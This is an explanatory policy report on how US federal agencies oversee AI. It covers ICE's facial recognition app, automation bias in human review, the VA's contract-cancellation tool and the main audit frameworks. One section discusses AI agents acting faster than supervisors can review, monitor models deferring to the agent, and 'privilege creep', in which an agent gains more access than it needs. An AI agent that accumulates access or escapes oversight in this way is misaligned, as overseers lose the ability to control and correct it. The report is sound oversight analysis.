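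The updated entry, dated June 12, states that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" but includes no monitoring results or error rate.

DHS defends the app as a faster way to confirm identities in the field, where officers have little information and must search several separate systems. Members of Congress had asked whether ICE tested the app before using it. According to the inventory, as MeriTalk noted, ICE "does not own and did not train, test, or evaluate" the underlying models, because they belong to CBP. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's requests for comment in January or July.

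Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that the app relies on the same systems CBP uses to verify travelers. It makes sense for CBP to test its own models, but a system that performs well at an airport counter, where people stand still and face a camera, may make more mistakes with a photo taken on a dark street. To meet M-25-21's testing rule, someone would have to test the app under the conditions in which ICE uses it.

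The privacy review raised a similar problem. DHS concluded in a preliminary analysis that the app required a privacy impact assessment, but ICE and CBP privacy officers decided that existing documents were "sufficient". In a coalition letter, the privacy group EPIC (2025) objected that nobody had assessed this particular app.

ICE has since planned to give local police a facial recognition app that checks immigration status. In *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, Cox (2026) reported in June that more than a thousand agencies could get access.

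### Why agencies fall short

The public knows about Mobile Fortify's unfinished safeguards because DHS classified the app as high-impact. Agencies decide for themselves whether a use is high-impact, and a lower classification means less work and less disclosure. Across the government, agencies listed 110 uses that were "presumed high-impact" but that they determined were not. DHS's January inventory included 46 of these, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

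ICE uses ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from documents such as arrest records and warrants, to help find people. DHS says that ELITE only supplies addresses, which officers review before deciding what to do. DHS also uses a set of surveillance towers that detect what is probably a person and alert border agents. It says the AI "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect.

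Froude (2026) responds in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. Her argument is stronger for the towers than for ELITE. An ICE officer can compare an address with the original warrant, while a border agent who checks an alert still won't know whom the tower failed to detect.

Most agencies haven't used the new category to avoid the rules, at least for systems they had already labeled. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had classed as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses that had neither of the earlier labels also became high-impact.

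The "high-impact" category is also unclear. Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision when it is meant to inform a person. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process. The agencies' inventories support her point. The Energy Department at first treated an office assistant as high-impact, while the SBA excluded a fraud-detection model from the category. GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026) found other gaps in OMB's guidance, including on privacy.

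Some AI uses do not appear in the public inventories. The Defense Department is exempt, and had 378 uses as of February 2026, according to GAO. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use ordinary commercial software instead of listing every use, unless a use is high-impact. Brookings notes that the inventories also leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort.

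Agencies also lack people who can do the work. Brookings found that about 1,600 of more than 56,000 federal technical job listings since 2016 mentioned AI skills. The government has posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. Many specialists hired under Biden were still on probation when the Trump administration began cutting staff, which made them easier to dismiss. Langevin adds that some chief AI officers have their own expert staff, while others hold the post temporarily or combine it with unrelated duties. But a shortage of staff doesn't explain everything. DHS has a large AI program, and the IRS had people who could check data but did not prioritize documenting their work.

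No outside body enforces the rules, so compliance depends on OMB. FedScoop's reports on the April deadline mention no case of OMB telling an agency to stop using a system. Even GAO's audits depend on agencies' cooperation. According to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026), four agencies gave GAO incomplete information during its 18-month audit of how DOGE handled data, and the SBA and VA did not engage with the audit. GAO could not establish whether the public's data had been protected.

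### Does the paperwork delay useful tools?

Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has complained that purchasing and security reviews often take so long that agencies end up with outdated products. Federal technologists told Brookings that agencies have a risk-averse culture and that new projects often depend on a supportive boss. Nearly 60 percent of the AI uses with a known status were still in the pilot or pre-deployment stage.

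The minimum practices are probably not the main cause of the delays. They apply to about one in eight listed uses, and the number of uses rose by about 70 percent while versions of the practices were in force. The people Brookings interviewed cited hiring, procurement and budgets as causes. An agency must start planning its budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so a model it plans to buy may be obsolete by the time the year starts.

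The complaint is stronger where agencies apply the safeguards to low-risk tools or have few staff. A full impact assessment for an AI office assistant takes time that specialists could spend on a fraud model. A small agency with one AI expert might reasonably give up on a helpful product if it can't arrange an independent review.

Delay can also lead to deaths. In its July update, DHS listed as retired a high-impact Coast Guard system for spotting people in distress in the water, which had been operating since September 2024. FedScoop's report gives no reason. The system may have worked badly, or the Coast Guard may have replaced it with a better one. But if it worked well and the Coast Guard dropped it only to avoid the paperwork, the safeguards made people less safe.

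## Does human review catch an AI system's mistakes?

Human review often misses an AI system's mistakes, at least when reviewers have many cases and see little besides the system's answer. Reviewers do better when they know the work, can check the answer against other evidence and form their own view first. OMB's memoranda require training and human oversight but don't specify which of these conditions reviewers will work under. OPM's advice on AI in hiring relies even more heavily on human review.

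### Forty-one policies and one assumption

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher, tested the assumption that people can do this job. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Most were laws or bills, and ten concerned American tools that score criminal defendants or families under suspicion of child neglect. He sorted them by what they ask of people:

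| What the policy relies on | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes systems, and a token reviewer is enough to escape the limits |
| Human discretion to overrule the algorithm | 14 | People tend to overrule it in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients are ineffective or very hard to achieve |

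Those ingredients are the authority to disagree, an understanding of how the algorithm works, and attention to all the relevant information. Many judges and caseworkers already have the authority. Explanations are supposed to provide the understanding, but in several studies they increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green also points to an old problem with automation. An agency buys a model because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to find the model's mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions.

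Green's other main claim is that a human reviewer makes a bad tool look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators should have done more, but they had not chosen the system. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, and thinks police should not use facial recognition at all.

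That last conclusion depends on a view about surveillance and civil liberties as well as on evidence about reviewers. Someone who sees facial recognition as a useful source of leads could accept all of Green's evidence on human error and support stricter rules on corroboration instead. The point about blame is harder to rebut, because it would hold even if reviewers were good at their job.

### What reviewers do in practice

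Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system raised no alarm. An investigator who suspends an honest claimant's payments because of a high fraud score makes an error of commission. Reviewing only flagged claims can't prevent errors of omission, because the reviewer never sees a fraudulent claim that the model passed.

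A study that Green cites found that police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a larger recent experiment in which 2,784 participants labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favorable attitude toward AI. Some agencies add such effort by requiring a written justification and a supervisor's approval before an employee overrules a score. If accepting the score takes one click, that rule may discourage good corrections as well as careless ones.

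People also reject good advice. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. An override can be right, since a judge may know something the score leaves out. But judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is much harder to defend. In Kentucky, judges at first adjusted to a tool's recommendations but later drifted back toward their earlier habits, so a study of only the first few months would have overstated the tool's lasting effect.

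The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, and gave them work they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as guessing whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used specialists on tasks that fit their jobs. Some studies did find bias among specialists on realistic tasks, but their evidence was much weaker.

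So some laboratory results probably exaggerate how badly a trained caseworker would do. But thirteen studies are not many, and working conditions matter as well as expertise. A caseworker who has to clear two hundred flags in a morning has the same reason to hurry as a Mechanical Turk worker.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes other research that found two ways to reduce over-reliance on AI during review. One is to ask people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. The other is to provide explanations, which helps when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An evaluation of the child-welfare tool used by the county government in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

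A benefits office could apply both findings by showing caseworkers the employer's report and a phone number on screen, and revealing the score only after they record a preliminary view. The 1988 computer matching law already requires a version of this, since agencies must verify a match independently. These steps take longer than clicking "confirm", so the agency would save less time than it hoped.

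### What a reviewer adds to a fraud model

In the disability example, the fraud model flagged 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so only about 15 percent of its 5,850 flags were right. Suppose a reviewer examines every flag and the agency suspends payments whenever the reviewer upholds the flag. The table assumes the reviewer never clears a real fraud. Its correction rates are illustrative, because the real rate varies with the task, the screen and the consequences for the reviewer.

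| Wrong flags the reviewer corrects | Honest people still suspended | Honest share of all suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,950 | 85% |
| 30% | 3,465 | 79% |
| 60% | 1,980 | 69% |
| 90% | 495 | 35% |

A reviewer who corrects 30 percent of the wrong flags spares 1,485 people a suspension, but almost four in five of the people who still lose their payments are honest. The reviewer would have to correct about 82 percent of the wrong flags for people committing fraud to make up half of those suspended.

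Improving the model could prevent more errors than human review does. If the model wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest claims, it would produce 990 wrong flags before any review. At a 5 percent error rate, 3,465 wrong flags would remain even after reviewers corrected 30 percent of them.

An agency can't judge its reviewers by how often they disagree with the model. In the same example, the 30 percent reviewer overrules 1,485 of 5,850 flags, or about one in four. A reviewer who cleared every fourth flag without reading it would have almost the same override rate, but would release about 225 frauds and only about 1,240 honest claimants. To tell the two reviewers apart, the agency would have to reinvestigate a sample of their decisions or slip in some closed claims with known answers.

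### Testing the reviewer before launch

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to find out whether human review catches the algorithm's mistakes. His alternative, "institutional oversight", would shift the burden from caseworkers to the agency's leaders, who would have to justify in writing both the use of the algorithm and its human review.

Under Green's proposal, agencies would first ask whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If the decision follows clear rules and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, the agency should rely mainly on the algorithm, because too much human involvement could make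 the results worse. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

Those tests would start with laypeople, who are cheap to recruit, and continue with the staff who would use the system. For the fraud model, the agency might give investigators a few hundred closed claims. One group would work without the model, another would see its scores from the start, and a third would see them only after recording a preliminary view. The agency would then compare how many honest people each group suspended and how many frauds it missed. If the investigators did best without the model, the agency would have no reason to buy it.

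Under Green's proposal, an agency would publish its evidence and could not use an algorithm until the public or an elected body had reviewed and approved it. Green suggests that federal agencies adapt the notice-and-comment procedure they use for regulations. After launch, agencies would keep tracking how staff used the algorithm.

Green found that none of the policies he surveyed required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before using it. M-25-21 also doesn't expressly require an agency to measure how many of the system's errors its reviewers catch.

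The proposal has drawbacks. A months-long trial and a public comment period would be a lot to ask for a modest tool, and Green would limit the process to high-stakes uses. Investigators who know they are in a trial may also be more careful than usual. Delay could hurt people too, because the agency keeps making decisions the old way during testing, and Green accepts that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than officials. But a small test on closed claims needs neither new technology nor a long wait, and it would show whether human review catches the system's mistakes, a question most agencies now leave open.

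### The contracts marked "munchable"

In 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs used an AI tool to help decide which contracts to cancel, and said people had reviewed the decisions. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the code and published its findings that June.

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, joined the project on March 17 and wrote the tool the next day. It gave a language model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract. He instructed the model to extract details such as the contract's value and to mark the contract "munchable" if the work wasn't essential, but to spare contracts for direct patient care. His instructions didn't explain how VA works or which contracts federal law requires.

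The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable," including one for a core part of VA's own purchasing system. It valued over a thousand of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Current models would probably misread fewer figures than the older ones Lavingia used, which were available through VA, but no model could determine from the opening pages of a contract whether a hospital depends on it.

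VA's spokesman said employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, had reviewed each decision several times. In *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025), he called the process a "deliberative, multi-level review". Lavingia said that he gave VA employees the list with the contracts marked "munchable" at the top, that they corrected the wrong values, and that no contract ended "without human review". He also said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output.

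ProPublica found that VA had canceled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research. The tool may not have caused the cancellations, since VA was already looking for cuts. Staff told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

The best evidence about the quality of VA's reviews comes from February, before the tool existed. On February 21, officials received 1,049 contract actions and had less than 11 hours to review them, clear them with senior managers and report on them, according to *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), an account of an inspector general's report on the blog Bureaucracy Times. Twenty people working without a break would have had under 13 minutes for each action. Some offices didn't finish, and one director told the inspector general that VA advisers and DOGE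 ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. An email from the same period limited staff to 255 characters to explain why a contract was essential.

When VA (2025) announced 585 contract cancellations in March, it nevertheless described "a thorough review of nearly 2,000 professional services contracts." It also said that career experts could stop a cancellation that would harm veterans, according to a letter released by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025). Some objections succeeded. VA had first planned to cancel more than 870 contracts, and its leaders paused some of those cancellations after the list leaked. Publicity may have contributed as much to those pauses as the internal review did.

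The inspector general reported in September 2026 that VA had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions under examination, worth about $1.1 billion. Mordowanec (2026) noted in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* that the other 1,775 may include contracts that officials considered ending and then kept. They can't all count as successes for human review, because about 1,300 actions on one of VA's lists were mostly supply orders that had ended on their own, including orders for wheelchair ramps.

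Heckman (2026) reported in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* that the terminations generally complied with contracting requirements. But the government may end a contract for its own convenience, so a termination can be lawful even if a hospital needed the service.

People failed to catch a computer's mistake when a VA tracking dashboard miscalculated contract values. The department told Congress that a single action was worth more than $21 billion, when the true figure was about $74 million. The officials who compiled the lists were unfamiliar with contracting terms. The dashboard wasn't the AI tool, but its error was far easier to notice than a wrong judgment about whether a laboratory needs its blood samples analyzed.

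Two senators asked the inspector general to examine the use of AI and how involved career experts were. Bureaucracy Times' account of the findings covers deadlines, lists and dollar values but doesn't mention the tool. VA could show whether its reviewers caught the tool's mistakes by publishing a record that matches each "munchable" label with the reviewer's evidence and the final decision, but it has not done so.

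### When the system acts faster than people can read

The fraud model and the contract tool each produce a list and take no further action. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and can act on other systems as it does so. The research institute FDD (2026) defines agents partly by their ability to do this "without continuous human oversight", and argues that existing frameworks don't fully cover the security weaknesses they introduce. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the related point that arrangements with a person in, on or over the loop assumed a system that hands its output to someone.

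Suppose an AI agent in a benefits office takes ten actions a minute, such as opening files, searching databases, writing to employers and changing records. In an eight-hour day it takes 4,800 actions. A supervisor who needs one minute to understand each action could review 480 of them, a tenth of the total, by doing nothing else all day.

Requiring approval only for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse makes the supervisor's workload manageable. The agent could search a database freely but would need approval to suspend anyone's payments. However, the supervisor would then depend on the agent for the evidence as well as the recommendation. If the agent misread an employer's reply forty steps earlier and left it out of its summary, the request for approval may look sound. Someone also has to decide in advance which actions are serious. A single letter to an employer seems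 harmless, but a thousand letters asking about suspected fraud could lead to people losing their jobs.

For these reasons, limits on what the agent can do are more dependable than a supervisor's attention. The agency could deny the agent access to the payment system, cap the number of records it can change in an hour, or delay each change for a day so that someone can reverse it. A second AI model could read all 4,800 actions, but it might also defer too much to the agent. *Trusting the Tool* reports that when language models checked software for security flaws with the help of another program's findings, some deferred to those findings more than others.

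The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with allied governments around May 1, 2026, for use in critical infrastructure and defense. The guidance warns that organizations have already given AI agents access to important systems without accounting for the risks, according to Strategic Partnerships' *Federal cybersecurity officials urge safeguards for agentic AI deployment*. ExecutiveGov reports that the guidance advises organizations to introduce agents gradually, monitor them rigorously and make clear who is accountable. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, it also calls for human approval of high-impact actions and addresses "privilege creep", in which an agent gradually gains more access than its work requires.

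The guidance is only advisory. M-25-21 is binding and covers AI agents in high-impact uses, but it largely lets each agency decide what form oversight takes. The problem of speed is more dangerous for military commanders, and the Pentagon has separate rules on human judgment in the use of weapons.

Many agencies may not yet be able to follow the advice. In a May 2026 survey of 275 federal technology and security leaders, reported by MeriTalk, only 24 percent said they had high or complete visibility into the software connections through which agents act. Netskope, which sponsored the survey, sells security products and has an interest in such findings. But if the figure is even roughly right, most agencies would struggle to identify the actions that need a person's approval, because they can't see everything their agents do.

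## Who audits AI systems, and against what standard?

Organizations that build or use AI systems in the United States do most of the checking themselves, and the main federal standards for those checks are voluntary. Bank examiners, inspectors general and GAO can demand records, but mostly from banks and government programs. No general federal law requires a private company to let independent auditors examine its AI.

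### How an audit works

Auditors first decide the audit's scope. For the disability agency's fraud model, they might examine only the model, or also the investigators who act on its scores. They then need criteria, the standards the system must meet, such as a maximum share of honest claims it may flag. Fairness is usable as a criterion only once someone decides which error rates to compare and how large a gap between them is acceptable.

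Auditors who can only submit claims to a model and read its scores have "black-box" access, which lets them measure errors but seldom explain them. With "white-box" access to the model's code and internal settings, and with its training data, they might discover that the model penalizes people who move often because past investigators did. They would also need old test results, emails and staff interviews to find out whether managers knew about the problem.

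Government auditors usually write up a finding in four parts: the criterion, the condition they found, its cause and its effect. Others decide the remedy. The agency can fix the model or stop using it, and a regulator or court may be able to require it to do so.

Four kinds of check go by the name of "audit" or "assessment", and they differ in who does the work:

| Check | Who does it | Advantage | Weakness |
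|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own assessment | The team that built the system | Knows the system and can see everything | Judges its own work |
| Internal audit | Separate staff in the same organization | Wide access and some distance from the builders | Answers to the same leaders |
| Independent audit | An outside firm or research group | No part in building or running the system | Often depends on the client for money and access |
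| Government inspection | Examiners, inspectors general or GAO | Legal power to obtain records | Limited staff and jurisdiction |

The "independent review" that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI is closest to an internal audit, because the reviewer can work for the same agency.

### The bank guidance of 2011 and its replacement

Banks were checking statistical models long before most federal agencies had any. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on "model risk", the danger of losing money by relying on a faulty or misused model. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7, in 2017.

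The three agencies replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026, and withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the central idea of the old guidance, "effective challenge". People with the expertise to criticize a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed should examine it throughout its life.

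Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2 percent of a group of borrowers will default. Validators first check whether the model's design and data make sense for those borrowers. They then compare the prediction with what happened, and keep doing so as the economy changes. If 5 percent default, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild the model. Internal auditors check whether the validators did this work properly, but don't repeat it.

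The principles also apply to models a bank buys. A vendor may refuse to share its code, but the bank should still learn how the product works and compare its outputs with real results.

The biggest change is that a bank will no longer face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring the guidance, although regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The 2011 version had no size threshold (Management Solutions, 2026), while the new one is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. One reason to relax the guidance was that some banks or examiners had apparently read the old version as requiring annual model validation. The OCC had to tell community banks in 2025 that it did not.

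The new guidance also excludes AI agents and generative AI such as chatbots. In its *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin, the OCC called them "novel and rapidly evolving" and promised a request for information about banks' use of them. The guidance therefore covers a conventional model that scores loan applicants but not an AI agent that collects the applicants' documents and decides what to do next.

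By June 2026, bank regulators were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On November 4, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework with sixteen components, including human control, testing, audit records and internal audit. Examiners are to consider what could happen if a system failed, how much it can do without human involvement, and how closely people supervise it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

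The OCC's supervisory framework for bank use of super intelligence is one of the more detailed federal documents on supervising AI agents, but it is written for examiners. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it imposes no new duties on banks. Recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism may also make it harder for examiners to press a bank about a weakness. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to drop these policies because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

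### GAO's questions for auditors

GAO wrote its AI accountability framework for people who audit government programs, though agencies and companies can use it too. It published the framework in June 2021, after a forum with experts from government, industry and nonprofits. The framework groups 31 key practices under four principles and gives questions for managers and auditors to use with each practice. Below, the aims are GAO's, and the questions apply them to the fraud model.

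| Principle | Aim | What an auditor could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Set up processes to manage, operate and oversee the system | Who can switch the model off, and has that person ever seen its error rate? |
| Data | Use reliable, representative data | Do the past fraud cases include rural claimants who share one doctor? |
| Performance | Produce results that fit the program's objectives | How many flagged claimants turned out to be honest? |
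| Monitoring | Keep the system reliable and relevant over time | Has the error rate changed since launch, and what change would lead the agency to retire the model? |

One of the practices under performance concerns human supervision. An auditor who wanted to test it at the disability agency would start with the written procedure, which should name the people who can overrule the model and the actions that need their approval. The auditor would then ask for:

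- training records for the investigators
- the number of flags each investigator handles in a day
- a copy of the screen they see when a flag arrives
- logs of how long they spent on each case and what they decided
- any reports of mistakes, and what managers did about them

These records show whether supervision was possible, but the auditor has to reopen some cases to learn whether it worked. Suppose the agency's target is for investigators to clear 60 percent of the people the model wrongly flags. The auditor draws 500 of the 5,850 flags at random, reinvestigates them, and finds that 423 concern honest people. The investigators had cleared 127 of those people, or 30 percent. With a sample of this size, the true figure is probably between 26 and 34 percent, so sampling error can't explain the missed target.

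In this finding, the criterion, or target, was 60 percent, and the condition, or actual result, was 30 percent. The cause may be that each investigator had fifty flags a day and saw little except the score. The effect was that about 1,485 more honest people lost their payments than would have if the investigators had met the target.

But the agency chose that target. M-25-21 doesn't set one, and if an agency had no target, the auditor would have to argue about whether 30 percent is good enough. GAO's framework helps auditors decide what to ask more than it helps them decide what result is acceptable.

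Auditors also need technical skills to apply the standard. An auditor who has never drawn a random sample or read a model's test results can collect every document on the list above and still miss the problem. Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist, told a Senate committee that "robust and independent audits" were important for making AI responsible and reliable, and warned that a lack of the necessary skills would make AI harder to manage (Ariga (2023)).

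### NIST's framework and its coming revision

The best-known American standard is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the voluntary framework that Congress ordered in the National AI Initiative Act. It sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, training and responsibility. The disability agency would name the official who answers for the fraud model.
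- **Map** covers the setting. The agency would write down what the model is for, whom it could hurt and how.
- **Measure** covers testing. The agency would track wrong flags, including differences between groups of claimants.
- **Manage** covers action. The agency would decide which risks to reduce first, and when to stop using the model.

Under "Measure", NIST suggests that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. An organization can therefore follow the framework without hiring an outside auditor. In July 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI, which covers risks such as confidently stated falsehoods and help with dangerous weapons.

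The framework defines a process rather than a fixed set of controls, according to arc42's *NIST AI RMF*. An auditor can therefore confirm that the agency measured its wrong flags, discussed them and recorded a decision, but cannot dispute a 5 percent error rate, because the framework sets no limit to compare it with.

NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework, as the 2025 AI Action Plan recommended. On December 9, 2026, it released a draft of the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" for public comment, using the administration's new term for AI (NIST, 2026). Artwork with the announcement shows the same four functions as version 1.0, which remains the finished edition until NIST completes the new one.

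### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Since 2019, a group of Democrats has tried to make companies study the effects of their own automated decisions. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the first Algorithmic Accountability Act that April. The bill would have applied to companies with more than $50 million in average annual revenue, companies with data on more than a million people or devices, and data brokers. They would have had to assess high-risk systems for accuracy, bias, privacy and security. They would have had to consult outside auditors and experts only if this was "reasonably possible", and could have kept the results to themselves.

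The sponsors rewrote the bill in 2022 and reintroduced it in 2023 and 2025. The later versions focus on decisions that seriously affect people's lives. EPIC (2025), a longtime supporter of the bill, lists these as decisions about education, employment, utilities, finances, health care, housing and legal services. The bill can cover a company because of its size or the amount of data it uses. The size thresholds include $50 million in average annual receipts or $250 million in equity value, according to PolicyRisk's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). The bill also covers some smaller firms that supply the larger ones.

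A large company that scores rental applicants for landlords, for example, would have to examine how an older screening method worked and what harm it did before replacing it, so that it could compare the old method with the new model. It would have to test the new model, including for differences between groups, and document the data behind it. It would also have to consider how applicants could contest a decision, try to reduce any serious harm it found, and continue this work after launch.

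The company would send the Federal Trade Commission a summary report, and the commission would put some of the information in a public database. According to Congress.wiki's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), the bill would also create a Bureau of Technology inside the commission and let state attorneys general sue. A separate section of the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) would leave state laws in place.

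Despite its name, the bill mostly requires companies to do their own impact assessments rather than undergo independent audits. Regulators would get a record they could check, and could punish companies that neglected it. The bill would apply only within the commission's jurisdiction, which excludes banks and government agencies, so the disability agency would not have to assess its fraud model.

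The Senate has not acted on its version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act since Wyden introduced it on June 25, 2025, and the House version has been in committee since September 19, 2025. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists 31 House sponsors, all Democrats. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027.

The lack of Republican support explains much of the bill's failure, but Democrats did not pass it in 2021 and 2022 either, when they controlled both chambers. Algorithm impact assessments got furthest as part of a broad privacy bill, which would have required them of large companies and which a House committee approved 53 to 2 in July 2022. That bill never reached the House floor, partly because of a dispute over whether it should override California's privacy law. A bipartisan majority of the committee was apparently willing to accept the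 assessments, at least as part of a larger deal.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 report

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the President on technology policy, made the fullest federal case for outside audits. It asked for public comments in April 2023 and published its conclusions in March 2024 in the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*. The report describes accountability as a chain in which documents, disclosures and access make independent evaluation possible, and evaluation contributes to consequences such as liability and regulation.

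If any part of the audit process is missing, the others lose much of their value. Auditors without access have little to evaluate, and a damning audit changes little if the company can ignore it.

NTIA made eight sets of recommendations:

- **On audits**, it wanted the government to work with outside groups on guidelines for audits and auditors, and to require independent evaluations of high-risk systems. Alan Davidson, who led NTIA, told reporters that audits should be mandatory for the highest-risk systems, such as those that directly affect physical safety or health, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024).
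- **On access**, it wanted better disclosures about AI systems, along with money for the people, tools and research that independent evaluation requires.
- **On liability**, it wanted the government to help work out how existing law applies to AI. Nextgov's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* (2024) noted that this bears on who is responsible when a system causes harm.

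It also recommended using federal contracts to demand sound practices from suppliers, and building the government's ability to track risks across industries.

NTIA had no power to impose any of this, and less than ten months later President Trump revoked the order on which much of Biden's AI policy rested. The purchasing recommendation has fared best, as OMB's current memoranda on buying AI make similar demands of vendors. The 2025 Action Plan, like NTIA, supported evaluation research, but it did not propose mandatory audits. Congress has passed no general rule on liability for AI. The White House accord has since given outside auditors a role, and some bills now before Congress would rely on independent verification bodies.

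### The case for and against outside audits

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticized NTIA's report, arguing that businesses should hire more AI developers and engineers instead of "more auditors and lawyers". Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they can adapt as the technology changes (ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024)). This argument seems right for a program that recommends films, but it is less convincing for a system that can cut off someone's income, because the people harmed by a mistake have no say in whether the company follows a voluntary framework.

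The lack of settled audit criteria is a harder problem. Davidson compared AI audits to the financial audits of public companies, which follow widely accepted accounting rules. AI auditors have no equivalent rule for how often a fraud-detection model may flag honest people, or for how reliably a chatbot must refuse requests for dangerous information, so two competent auditors could examine the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

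AI audits could begin before standards are settled, as financial audits did. In the 1930s, Congress required companies selling securities to the public to provide audited accounts while accounting principles were still taking shape, and the demand for audits helped produce the standards. AI auditors could start with narrow questions, such as whether a model's error rate matches the vendor's claim, which they can answer even if nobody agrees on what "trustworthy" means. The risk of starting early is that whatever is easy to measure becomes the standard, and companies learn to do well on that and little else.

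An auditor that depends on an AI developer for its fees has a reason not to upset the developer. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the next year after its accounts proved badly misleading. In 2002, Congress barred auditors of public companies from selling many other services to those clients and created a board to inspect the auditors.

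Inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board haven't made every financial audit dependable. The board reported that in 46 percent of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. It selects many audits for inspection because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. No comparable board currently oversees AI auditors.

Audits may be more accurate when the companies being audited don't choose or pay the auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone recheck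 a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. AI systems are harder to measure than factory emissions, so rechecks would cost more and be less conclusive, but random assignment and a central fund could also be used for AI audits.

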